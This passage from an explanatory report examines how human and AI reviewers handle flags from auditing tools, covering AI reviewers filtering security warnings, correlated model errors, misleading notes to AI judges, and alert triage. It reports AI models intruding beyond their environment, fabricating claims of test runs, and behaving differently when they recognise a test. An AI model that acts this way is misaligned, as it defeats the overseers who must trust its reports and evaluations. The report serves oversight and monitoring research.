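| The person distrusts AI | Towards disbelief of the AI they are checking | Moderate. Beck and colleagues had a large sample, but attitudes were not randomly assigned. |
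| The person expects the examined system to be right | Towards belief in its answers, and so perhaps towards disbelief of flags about it | Moderate for answers and weak for flags, which Recchia and colleagues did not test. |
| The person has evidence that didn't come through the tool | Towards the correct decision, more clearly for missed risks than for false alarms | Moderate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real decisions, but without random assignment. |
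| Disagreeing takes extra work | Towards agreement | Moderate for a small effect, from the randomized experiment by Beck and colleagues. |

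## Does it help to put an AI reviewer between the tool and the person?

Some organizations have a second AI model, an AI reviewer, check the evidence behind each flag before a person examines it, because software doesn't get tired and can read far more than any team of people. The reviewer then either drops the flag or passes it on.

Audits of frontier models already use parts of this arrangement. Anthropic used Claude to sort flagged transcripts when it searched for break-ins by its own models, and staff at OpenAI review only the more serious cases that a monitoring model flags. AI reviewers may be more consistent than people. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the automated check blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate throughout a session, while people blocked fewer as it went on, according to the website Hyrax.

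Using an AI reviewer also has risks. The reviewer may make the same mistakes as the first tool, and people normally don't see the flags it drops. The best measurements of these risks come from software security, where researchers can establish which warnings were right.

### What a filter removes

AI reviewers can remove most false alarms. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested AI agents on the output of four programs that scan source code for security flaws. At least one of the scanners had flagged more than 92% of the harmless cases in a standard set of small test programs. The best agent reduced that to 6.3%, but they warn that aggressive filtering can also suppress real vulnerabilities.

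Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, measured this drawback on 200 warnings about Android driver code, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. They compared their own system, Evident, with filters in which an AI makes the decision. All the results in the table are for GPT-5.5, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Filter | False alarms dropped (of 160) | Real bugs dropped (of 40) | Warnings left for a person | Share of these that are real |
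|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, a coding agent | 124 | 18 | 58 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 66 | 44% |
| BugLens, an AI-based filter | 127 | 14 | 59 | 44% |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 98 | 41% |

About two in five of the remaining warnings are real in every case, so a person who saw only those warnings couldn't tell that one filter dropped 18 real bugs and another dropped none. A team therefore can't judge an AI reviewer by the quality of the flags it passes on.

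In Evident, the AI writes a small program that recreates the conditions in which the suspicious code runs. A conventional program analyser then tries to prove that the error can't occur there. The system drops the warning only if the analyser succeeds and automatic checks find no sign that the small program left out relevant inputs or steps. When Li and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.5 the analyser's results and let it decide which warnings to drop, it dropped four real bugs and slightly fewer false alarms than Evident did.

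Evident's perfect record may not hold elsewhere. One detector had found 39 of the 40 bugs, and the researchers developed the automatic checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different AI model. AI auditors also have no analyser that could prove a language model isn't deceptive. But they can keep a flag open until there is positive evidence against it. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard that keeps all the findings in a batch if the AI reviewer crashes or returns an unreadable answer.

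An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both wrongly dismissed a counterintuitive flag for one of the 40 bugs. The detector warned that a program could write past the end of a list with 16 places. Just before writing, the program checks that a number supplied by the user is no greater than 16, which seems to rule out the error. But certain large negative numbers pass the check and become 17 when the program converts them to a shorter format.

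A person who rechecked the AI reviewer's dismissals might therefore have agreed with this one. Spot checks also miss rare mistakes. A random sample of 100 dismissals has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal if 2% of all dismissals are wrong, but only about a 10% chance if 0.1% are.

### Do several AI reviewers help?

A team could use two AI reviewers and drop a flag only if both dismiss it. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 20% of correct flags, the team would lose 4% of correct flags when the reviewers' errors are independent, but 20% when they make exactly the same errors.

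Studies suggest that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Choosing a model from another company may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider.

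An AI reviewer that sees different evidence may add more than one that reads the same transcript again. In the Mythos 5 intrusion, a second monitor that read the model's statements about being in a simulation could easily have made the same mistake as the first. A record of which computers the model had contacted could have exposed that mistake.

### False reassurance and false alarms

AI reviewers often receive notes from other tools, and some of those notes are wrong. *Trusting the Tool* tested how models respond to such notes in 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations. The audits used 916 pairs of functions from real software, each pair consisting of a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Models judged whether a function was safe, using the code and notes from a program analyser. Some notes gave a false assurance that a safety check was present, and others gave a false alarm that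 one was missing.

False assurances lowered the models' detection of vulnerable functions by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms didn't significantly lower any model's accuracy. They raised the share of repaired functions that one DeepSeek model correctly judged safe, from 67% to 79%.

According to the researchers, when a note raises an alarm that a check is missing, the model looks for the check and usually finds it. When a note gives an assurance that the check is there, the model tends to repeat the claim without looking. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers explicitly asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, which suggests that it could recognize most false assurances but usually didn't check them unless asked.

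This explicit check also led the model to refute 45% of the true warnings, so it was less than twice as likely to refute a false warning as a true one. If a warning had a 50% chance of being right, a refutation should lower that only to about 36%. An AI reviewer that drops every flag it refutes could lose many correct ones, even if it rarely accepts false ones.

Having the model check claims in a separate call, then showing it which ones the code contradicted, helped when the assurances were false. In a test on new functions, the DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% with false assurances and did not change with true ones. Qwen-Plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, a gain that could be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in an early test, but the gain fell to about 8 points on other functions and was no longer significant.

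The functions were short and presented in isolation, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Even so, the result suggests a risk that an AI reviewer auditing a model will stop looking because an interpretability tool reports no sign that the model recognized a test.

False alarms can also mislead AI reviewers. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that could run code and search databases to check another agent's work. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and passed the work. When the researchers added a false note that an expert had found some requirements unmet, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the work. False notes claiming success or failure overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure did more damage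 than notes claiming success.

The two studies may differ because of what their notes contained. The false alarms in *Trusting the Tool* named a specific missing check, so a model could look for it. The notes in the other study gave an expert's overall verdict without naming the fault, which is much harder to refute. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests giving an AI reviewer the first tool's specific claim and evidence without its overall verdict.

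Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts reduced both the harm and the benefit of the notes. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning reduced the share of correct verdicts that the notes overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that they corrected from 30% to 12%.

### Long accounts of careful work

An AI reviewer may also read another system's account of how it checked its own work. Chen and colleagues tested whether such accounts hide errors. Five AI overseers made 4,551 judgements on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. Half of the recommended restaurants failed one criterion. The researchers varied the assistant's account from none to a long description of its checks, which sometimes included a false claim to have verified the failed criterion.

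The long accounts didn't hide the errors, since the overseers rejected more than 99% of the bad recommendations whether they saw a long account or none. However, a customer review that disproved the bad recommendation was always on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether a persuasive account could hide an error that overseers would have to search for.

Longer accounts made some AI overseers reject more good recommendations. For the most affected model, Qwen3-Next-80B, wrongful rejections rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the longest. The increases were smaller for the two frontier models, from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both come from the same developer, so the study can't show what made them more stable.

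In the version of the test that produced these figures, the overseers couldn't tell which restaurant each customer review described. With the longest account, adding the restaurant names lowered Qwen's rate of wrongful rejections from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, Qwen wrongly rejected recommendations more often when it had the longest account than when it had none. Its stated confidence didn't help identify these errors, averaging 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

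A susceptible AI reviewer may wrongly conclude that an audited model's work is faulty if the model describes its own checks at length, and may reject a red-teaming agent's correct flag if the agent does the same.

### Why AI agents dismiss real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on computer security alerts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Their agents received one alert at a time, could search the network's records, and had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from attacks. The researchers compared five ways of organizing the work, ranging from a single pass with a few searches to repeated searching, voting and self-review. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

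Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One agent dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search returned a record. An empty search is evidence against an attack only if a real attack would probably have left a record where the agent looked, and none of the five approaches checked this.

Self-review made the results worse. In one approach, the agent reviewed its own decisions, which corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. In another, the agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, which corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although a wrong dismissal could end the investigation permanently.

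The five approaches missed different attacks, even though they used the same model. A team that escalated every alert chosen by any of the five would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), compared with 134 for the best single approach, but would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and commits to a conclusion, a separate agent challenges it, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The challenger sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning. The judge can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete investigation. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other approaches sent 8.5% to 14.0%.

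AIDA's challenger and judge mostly removed false alarms and probably weren't the main reason it missed fewer attacks. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system. In the full test, the judge reversed 31 decisions, all of them wrong escalations of harmless alerts. The investigating agent's instructions not to treat an empty search as proof of safety may explain more of the improvement, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

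The low miss rate also depends on the kinds of attack in the test. Two kinds of web scanning caused 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of the other five. But in a second test with more varied attacks, it missed one of 20. In an audit of AI models, an AI reviewer's good overall result may likewise come almost entirely from handling common faults well.

### How the biases compare with people's

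People and AI reviewers respond similarly to being contradicted. The notes in Brown and colleagues' study changed a wrong verdict by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a right one in 30% of cases, and a right one to a wrong one in 18%. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, the corresponding figures for people contradicted by an AI were 34% and 20%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks differed and the people had already given an answer. But both groups were poor at telling correct contradictions from incorrect ones.

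AI judges also rank sources in similar ways. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that they favoured answers labelled as coming from a human, then those labelled as coming from an AI, then those from an unknown source. When the researchers added an "expert" label, GPT-4o favoured it most. An AI reviewer might therefore discount another tool's flag and accept the same flag from a person.

Explanations seem to affect people and AI overseers differently. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people find AI advice more credible when it comes with a fluent explanation, and they are less likely to verify automated advice when they have a lot to think about. In Chen and colleagues' test, longer explanations made some AI overseers more suspicious.

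| Situation | People | AI reviewers | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's verdict contradicts theirs | Sometimes give up a correct answer | Sometimes give up a correct answer | Yes |
| A search finds nothing against a conclusion | Laypeople grew surer of GPT-4's wrong answers | Agents dismissed most attack alerts | Yes |
| The verdict is wrongly harsh | Teachers corrected an AI's harsh grades less than a colleague's | Vague false verdicts of failure misled judges, but models disputed specific false alarms | Partly |
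| The work comes with a long or fluent account | Tend to find it more credible | Some reject more correct work | No |
| The session is long | Blocked fewer dangerous commands | Anthropic's automated check stayed steady | No |

These comparisons combine different tasks, and Chen and colleagues point out that their study had no human group. If the pattern holds for audits, a person would add little protection where they share the AI reviewer's bias. For example, an AI reviewer might dismiss a flag after a search finds nothing, and a person checking the dismissal might be reassured by the same result. That person would need to know what the AI reviewer had searched for and whether the search would have revealed a real fault.

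## How can a surprising flag be turned into a useful investigation?

A person who receives a flag depends on other people's choices about what the screen shows, when the flag arrives, how much time there is for tests, and what happens to the flag after the decision. Software companies and laboratory researchers have tested several such arrangements, but rarely on flags about the behaviour of AI models.

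### Judging the case before seeing the flag

A team can ask reviewers to judge a case before showing them the flag, so that they can't simply adopt the tool's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but left out the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing, because they push people to think before accepting advice.

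| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did far better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants who had to think first probably also rejected more correct suggestions. The averages imply that they answered correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately.

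The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. Participants found these designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates with and without AI advice. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average was 0.51. Their estimates moved towards the AI's whether its advice was better or worse than their own estimates,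 and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

These studies mostly concern people who follow advice too readily. When a flag is counterintuitive, the greater danger may be that a reviewer who has just approved a transcript will defend that approval. The radiologists in PRAIM judged each image first and then rejected many of the alerts. *Who Goes First?* (2022), which compared judging first with seeing the AI findings first among 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI findings may help most when they disrupt the reader's thinking least.

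A team may still want to record the reviewer's first judgement. These records show which flags contradicted the reviewer and, after enough cases, how often there was a real fault when the reviewer found none, which is the prior probability needed for Bayes' rule. A probability is more useful here than a verdict. A reviewer who wrote "5%" and then receives a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 can calculate that the estimate should rise to about 32%, and has less to defend than someone who wrote "no problem".

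Reviewers who receive only flagged transcripts know before they start that a tool has found something, so their first judgement isn't independent. The team can fix this by mixing in some unflagged transcripts. The main drawback is the extra reading time.

### Evidence a reviewer can check

Explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A flag should therefore come with the easiest check that could prove it wrong. In Anthropic's browser-game example, the label "fabricated" is hard to assess, but "the model reports test runs, and this session had no way to run code" takes seconds to verify.

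The check must also be able to reveal the fault. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A reviewer who sees "all checks passed" beside a flag could take the same shortcut unless the screen also lists which of those checks would have failed if the flag were right.

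Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to reason with from help that does part of the reasoning for them. When HAAC suggested attacks, 21 of the 71 students ignored them, 33 used only the suggested attacks, and 17 combined them with their own. When HAAC supplied a finished assessment or report, most students kept it. The two kinds of help came at different stages of the work, which could also explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason to show the relevant passage before the tool's severity score.

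People who see an AI's answer also become less willing to leave a question open. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for correct answers raised the 1% to only 7%, although across several experiments it also made people override the advice more often and answer more accurately. Reviewers may therefore rarely press an "investigate" button if it appears next to the tool's verdict. A team could make investigation the default and ask reviewers for a short reason before they accept or dismiss a flag, so that accepting and dismissing take the same amount of work.

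The screen can also show how likely a real problem has to be before a flag deserves action. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. A reviewer who sees that threshold might not dismiss an alert with a 12% chance of being a real attack. But Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea only in a simulation, with fixed rules in place of analysts.

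Each of these additions takes some of the reviewer's attention. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. A team might reserve the more demanding screens for flags that contradict the reviewer's first judgement.

### Facebook's nightly list

When and where a flag arrives can matter as much as what it contains. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook introduced Infer, a tool that looks for bugs in code without running it. At first, Infer checked the company's whole Android codebase every night. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were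 false.

The team then had Infer comment on each code change during code review. The share of reported issues that developers fixed rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false reports had not changed.

One reason developers gave is that a report about old code forces them to drop one problem and recall another, whereas during a review they are already thinking about the code. The other is that a comment on a new change reaches the person who wrote that change, while an old bug may belong to someone who has left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) adds that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important signal gets lost among minor ones.

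Timing may not explain the whole increase, because the nightly run covered code already in use, while the comments covered only problems that a new change introduced. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code that was already checked in. Google's engineers attribute this to a survivor effect, since testing and review have usually caught the errors that matter by then. Some of Facebook's old bugs may likewise have been less worth fixing.

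An audit team could send a flag to the people who ran the test while they still have the test environment open and remember what each instruction was for. They can often say at once whether a deleted file was part of the scenario. But they may have an interest in a clean result, and may not know how to judge an interpretability tool's output.

Facebook used a separate route for warnings that need specialist knowledge. Its security tool, Zoncolan, sends them to the security engineer on call, who comments on the code change when necessary. Security staff can also search all the tool's alarms at any time. Facebook tolerated more false alarms from Zoncolan because a missed security bug can do more harm. Even so, more than 80% of its reports led to action. Facebook also counted bugs its tools had missed that were discovered in other ways, which an audit team can't do by tracking only what happens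 to its flags.

### Google's "Not useful" button

Google had a similar failure with a tool called FindBugs. Developers there rarely used a dashboard of its nightly results, so in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing the warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

Google's next system, Tricorder, shows warnings during code review and judges them by whether developers act on them. In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) define an "effective false positive" as any warning the user chooses not to act on, even if it is correct. Each warning has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons, and clicking "Not useful" files a bug report with the team responsible for that check. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10%, the Tricorder team disables the check until the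 responsible team improves it. In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

Some complaints were about correct warnings. One check flagged code that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check had miscounted. In every case the check was right, and the developer had used a type of placeholder that the function doesn't accept. The team added this rule to the message, and the complaints stopped. For another check, Sadowski and colleagues traced 75% of the bug reports to developers misreading the message.

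If Google had only counted clicks, it would have treated these correct warnings as faults in the checks. It avoided this mistake because each click sent the case to someone who understood the check. An auditing tool's developers could use the same method to learn, for example, that reviewers take "the model represents this as a test" to mean "the model is cheating".

But Google's 10% limit would be harmful in an audit. In the worked example with 100 problems in 100,000 transcripts, 92% of flags are false, yet most are still worth checking. The limit suits a company that can easily fix most bugs after release and doesn't want its developers to lose patience. An audit team would do better to copy the complaint system and set its own limit based on how much harm a missed fault could do.

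Google also stopped letting individual developers customize their results. Objective-C programmers had been hiding all the results from one style checker. When they no longer could, they complained, and Google discovered that a checker meant for C++ had been running on their files.

### Deciding which flags to read first

Risk-based alerting, a method from computer security, scores alerts partly by what else has happened on the same machine or account. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in one day may indicate an infection. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, used this idea to rank the alerts in eight datasets. The best single clue was how many different detection rules had raised an alert around the same time. A score that combined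 five clues ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the rules' existing severity labels.

The table shows how many true alerts an analyst would find by reading only the top tenth of the ranking, in the two datasets where true alerts were rarest.

| Alerts in the dataset | True alerts | Found with the risk score | Found with severity labels |
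|---|---|---|---|
| 9,186 | 44 | 43 | About 29 |
| 1,819 | 51 | 50 | About 8 |

The analyst could therefore skip 90% of the alerts and miss one true alert in each dataset. This doesn't necessarily mean missing an attack, since an attack can raise many alerts. The ranking worked on these data, but all of the attacks were simulated and no analysts took part, so the test doesn't show that it relieves fatigue. In the larger dataset, about 95% of the alerts in the top tenth would still be false. The score also depends on later alerts, which delays it by about half an hour. When it used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%.

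The rarity of an alert type was an unreliable clue to whether an alert was true. Ranking alerts by rarity put true ones above false ones 99% of the time in one dataset but 2% in another, and on average it was no better than chance. The attacks at the Illinois supercomputing centre did stand out, but for their rare combinations of alert types, which is closer to variety than to the rarity of a single type.

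An audit team could similarly give priority to a model that several different tools have flagged. But a counterintuitive flag often comes from only one tool. In the support conversation, only the interpretability tool raised a warning, so a ranking based on the variety of tools would have put that warning near the bottom. A team that ranks its flags this way should reserve some time for flags drawn at random from the rest of the list.

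### What four practitioners wanted from an audit

Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce, after each had tried HAAC and looked through the students' findings. They disagreed about where to start. One started with the most frequent type of failure and asked whether the model or a missing moderation filter had caused it. Another put severity before frequency, and a third would escalate any privacy or fairness problem, however rare. If only one person sees a flag, that person's priorities may decide whether anyone investigates it.

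Practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered. HAAC's dashboard shows failed attacks as well as successful ones, so a practitioner can see whether five successful attacks came from six attempts or six hundred. One practitioner also asked who had taken part and what the label "safety" included.

They also wanted to repeat an attack after a fix, "to reproduce the same conditions". For this, Park and colleagues recommend keeping the attack's goal, the full sequence of messages, the relevant context and the basis for judging the result. The record should also show which parts an AI wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the target and the auditing agents were used.

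The version numbers matter because a lower count of failures after a fix may come from a change in the detector. The practitioners also wanted to check the auditing agents themselves. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." They wanted to know when someone had last updated the agents' attack strategies and whether the agents' suggestions were becoming repetitive. Another practitioner worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages".

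Four interviews of about an hour each can't establish what most practitioners need, or whether better records would lead to better decisions. But the demand for repeatable attacks fits what happened at Anthropic, where reruns from saved points in the transcripts overturned the company's first interpretation of its models' intrusions.

### A worked investigation

In the support conversation flagged in Anthropic's audit, the model refused to make major life decisions for a dependent user, while an interpretability tool described the model's internal state as representing a test. The reviewer wants to know whether the model would treat a real user differently. The example below uses invented numbers, and its procedure combines checks that Anthropic and peralice have used separately.

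To reproduce the flag, the reviewer first reruns the conversation 20 times with the same version of the model, and the tool mentions a test in 18 runs. They also apply the tool to 20 real conversations on similar subjects, from users who consented, and it mentions a test in two. The tool is therefore about nine times as likely to mention a test in a test conversation as in a real one. If the rates had been equal, the flag would have been of little use.

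Next, the reviewer prepares two versions of the conversation that differ in a single line. In the first, the line identifies the conversation as part of a test, and in the second, it is a neutral sentence of the same length. The model continues each version 200 times from the point where the user asks it to decide for them. People who don't know which version they are reading mark every reply in which the model takes over the decision.

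Before the runs start, the reviewer writes down which results would change the decision. Otherwise, they could explain away almost any outcome.

| Failure rate with the neutral line minus failure rate with the test line | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero | Accept that the model behaves differently when told of a test |
| Any result with a 95% confidence interval entirely below 3 points | Dismiss that claim for this kind of conversation |
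| Anything else | Run more conversations or leave the question open |

Suppose the model takes over the decision in 4 of the 200 runs with the test line (2%) and in 18 of the 200 with the neutral line (9%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 11, so the reviewer accepts the claim. A smaller experiment could easily have missed the effect, because 20 runs with a true failure rate of 9% have a 15% chance of producing no failures.

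If the two versions had given the same result, the reviewer would have needed one more check before dismissing the claim. The model seems to have recognized a test in the original conversation even though nothing there mentioned one, so it might also recognize one in the version with the neutral line. Both groups of runs would then show how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The reviewer can check whether the tool mentions tests less often in the neutral version. If it doesn't, they need to make both versions more realistic and start again.

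A second method should have different weaknesses from the first. The test line might make a model more careful for reasons unrelated to grading, so the reviewer also steers the model's internal state away from the representation of a test, without changing the text. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so they compare the result with equally strong steering in a random direction. If only the targeted steering raises the failure rate, the results of the two methods support each other. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed the test would add little.

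Finally, the reviewer judges each claim separately. They accept that the model represented the conversation as a test and that its behaviour in such conversations depends partly on being told about a test. They don't conclude that it meant to deceive anyone, because none of the runs tested its motive. The team then stops treating good behaviour in similar tests as strong evidence about real use, and it saves both versions to run again on the next model.

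This takes hundreds of runs and several days of work, so a team can't do it for every flag. The team can stop after the first step if the tool mentions tests just as often in real conversations.

### After the flag is closed

A team can ask reviewers to record a more specific reason for dismissing a flag than "false positive". Google benefited from this kind of feedback when its complaint system revealed which messages people had misread. However, this is one company's experience rather than a controlled test. A reviewer in a hurry can also type a meaningless reason.

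Most exclusions in the SigmaHQ rules have lasted by default. An expiry date could prevent this, because someone would have to renew the exclusion or let it lapse when the date arrives. The SigmaHQ data show the problem, but they aren't a test of this proposal. Renewal could also become automatic unless the reviewer sees what the exclusion has been hiding. The team could keep a silent log of the excluded alerts and attach a few to the renewal request.

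Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for human oversight include re-examining past decisions. Re-examining a random sample of dismissed flags gives an estimate of how many were wrongly dismissed, a figure missing from PRAIM. Suppose a team has dismissed 1,000 flags, and a second reviewer investigates 100 of them at random without knowing the first reviewer's reasons. If two of those flags were right, the best estimate is 20 wrong dismissals in total, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 70. If none of 300 sampled dismissals is wrong, the true rate of wrong dismissals is probably below 1%. The second reviewer must run a new test, not just reread the transcript.

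Planted test cases measure reviewers directly. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags so that supervisors can see how many the screeners catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, a test of this kind, shows that one planted command per session can reveal a serious lack of attention, but not that regular planting makes people more attentive.

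An audit team would need to plant many false flags and many true ones, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. But frequent planting changes how reviewers respond, because people who encounter more real problems become more willing to report one. Planted faults may also be easier to recognize than natural ones, so reviewers could learn to tell which faults were planted.

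### Can people keep doing this work?

Mitchell and colleagues object that supervising AI wears down the abilities it requires. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, and tired people approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim. The systems may then learn to produce more of that output, which makes the next review harder.

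Mitchell and colleagues conclude that better screens won't be enough and propose changing the job too. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers wouldn't have to meet a target for the number of reviews, and they wouldn't review output they benefit from approving. Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to look good on the measures. Their position paper collects and argues for these proposals but doesn't test them.

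The objection applies most clearly to triage, in which a reviewer approves or dismisses one similar item after another. It applies less to an investigation like the one above, in which the reviewer designs a comparison, predicts a result and checks the prediction. Such an investigation exercises the skills that Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose. A team that assigns all triage to some people and all investigations to others may therefore exhaust the first group and leave it with no way to learn from its mistakes.

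Researchers have little evidence about how people cope with oversight work over months. Most experiments on human-AI interaction are short laboratory studies, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which instead followed people's oversight work in their everyday jobs for three months. It lists a variety of skills, a sense of meaning and contact with other people among the things that make such work good. For audits of AI models, nobody can yet say how many flags a person can investigate in a week before their judgement suffers. A team could find out for its own reviewers by planting a few cases every week, and could give reviewers fewer flags when they begin to miss the planted cases.
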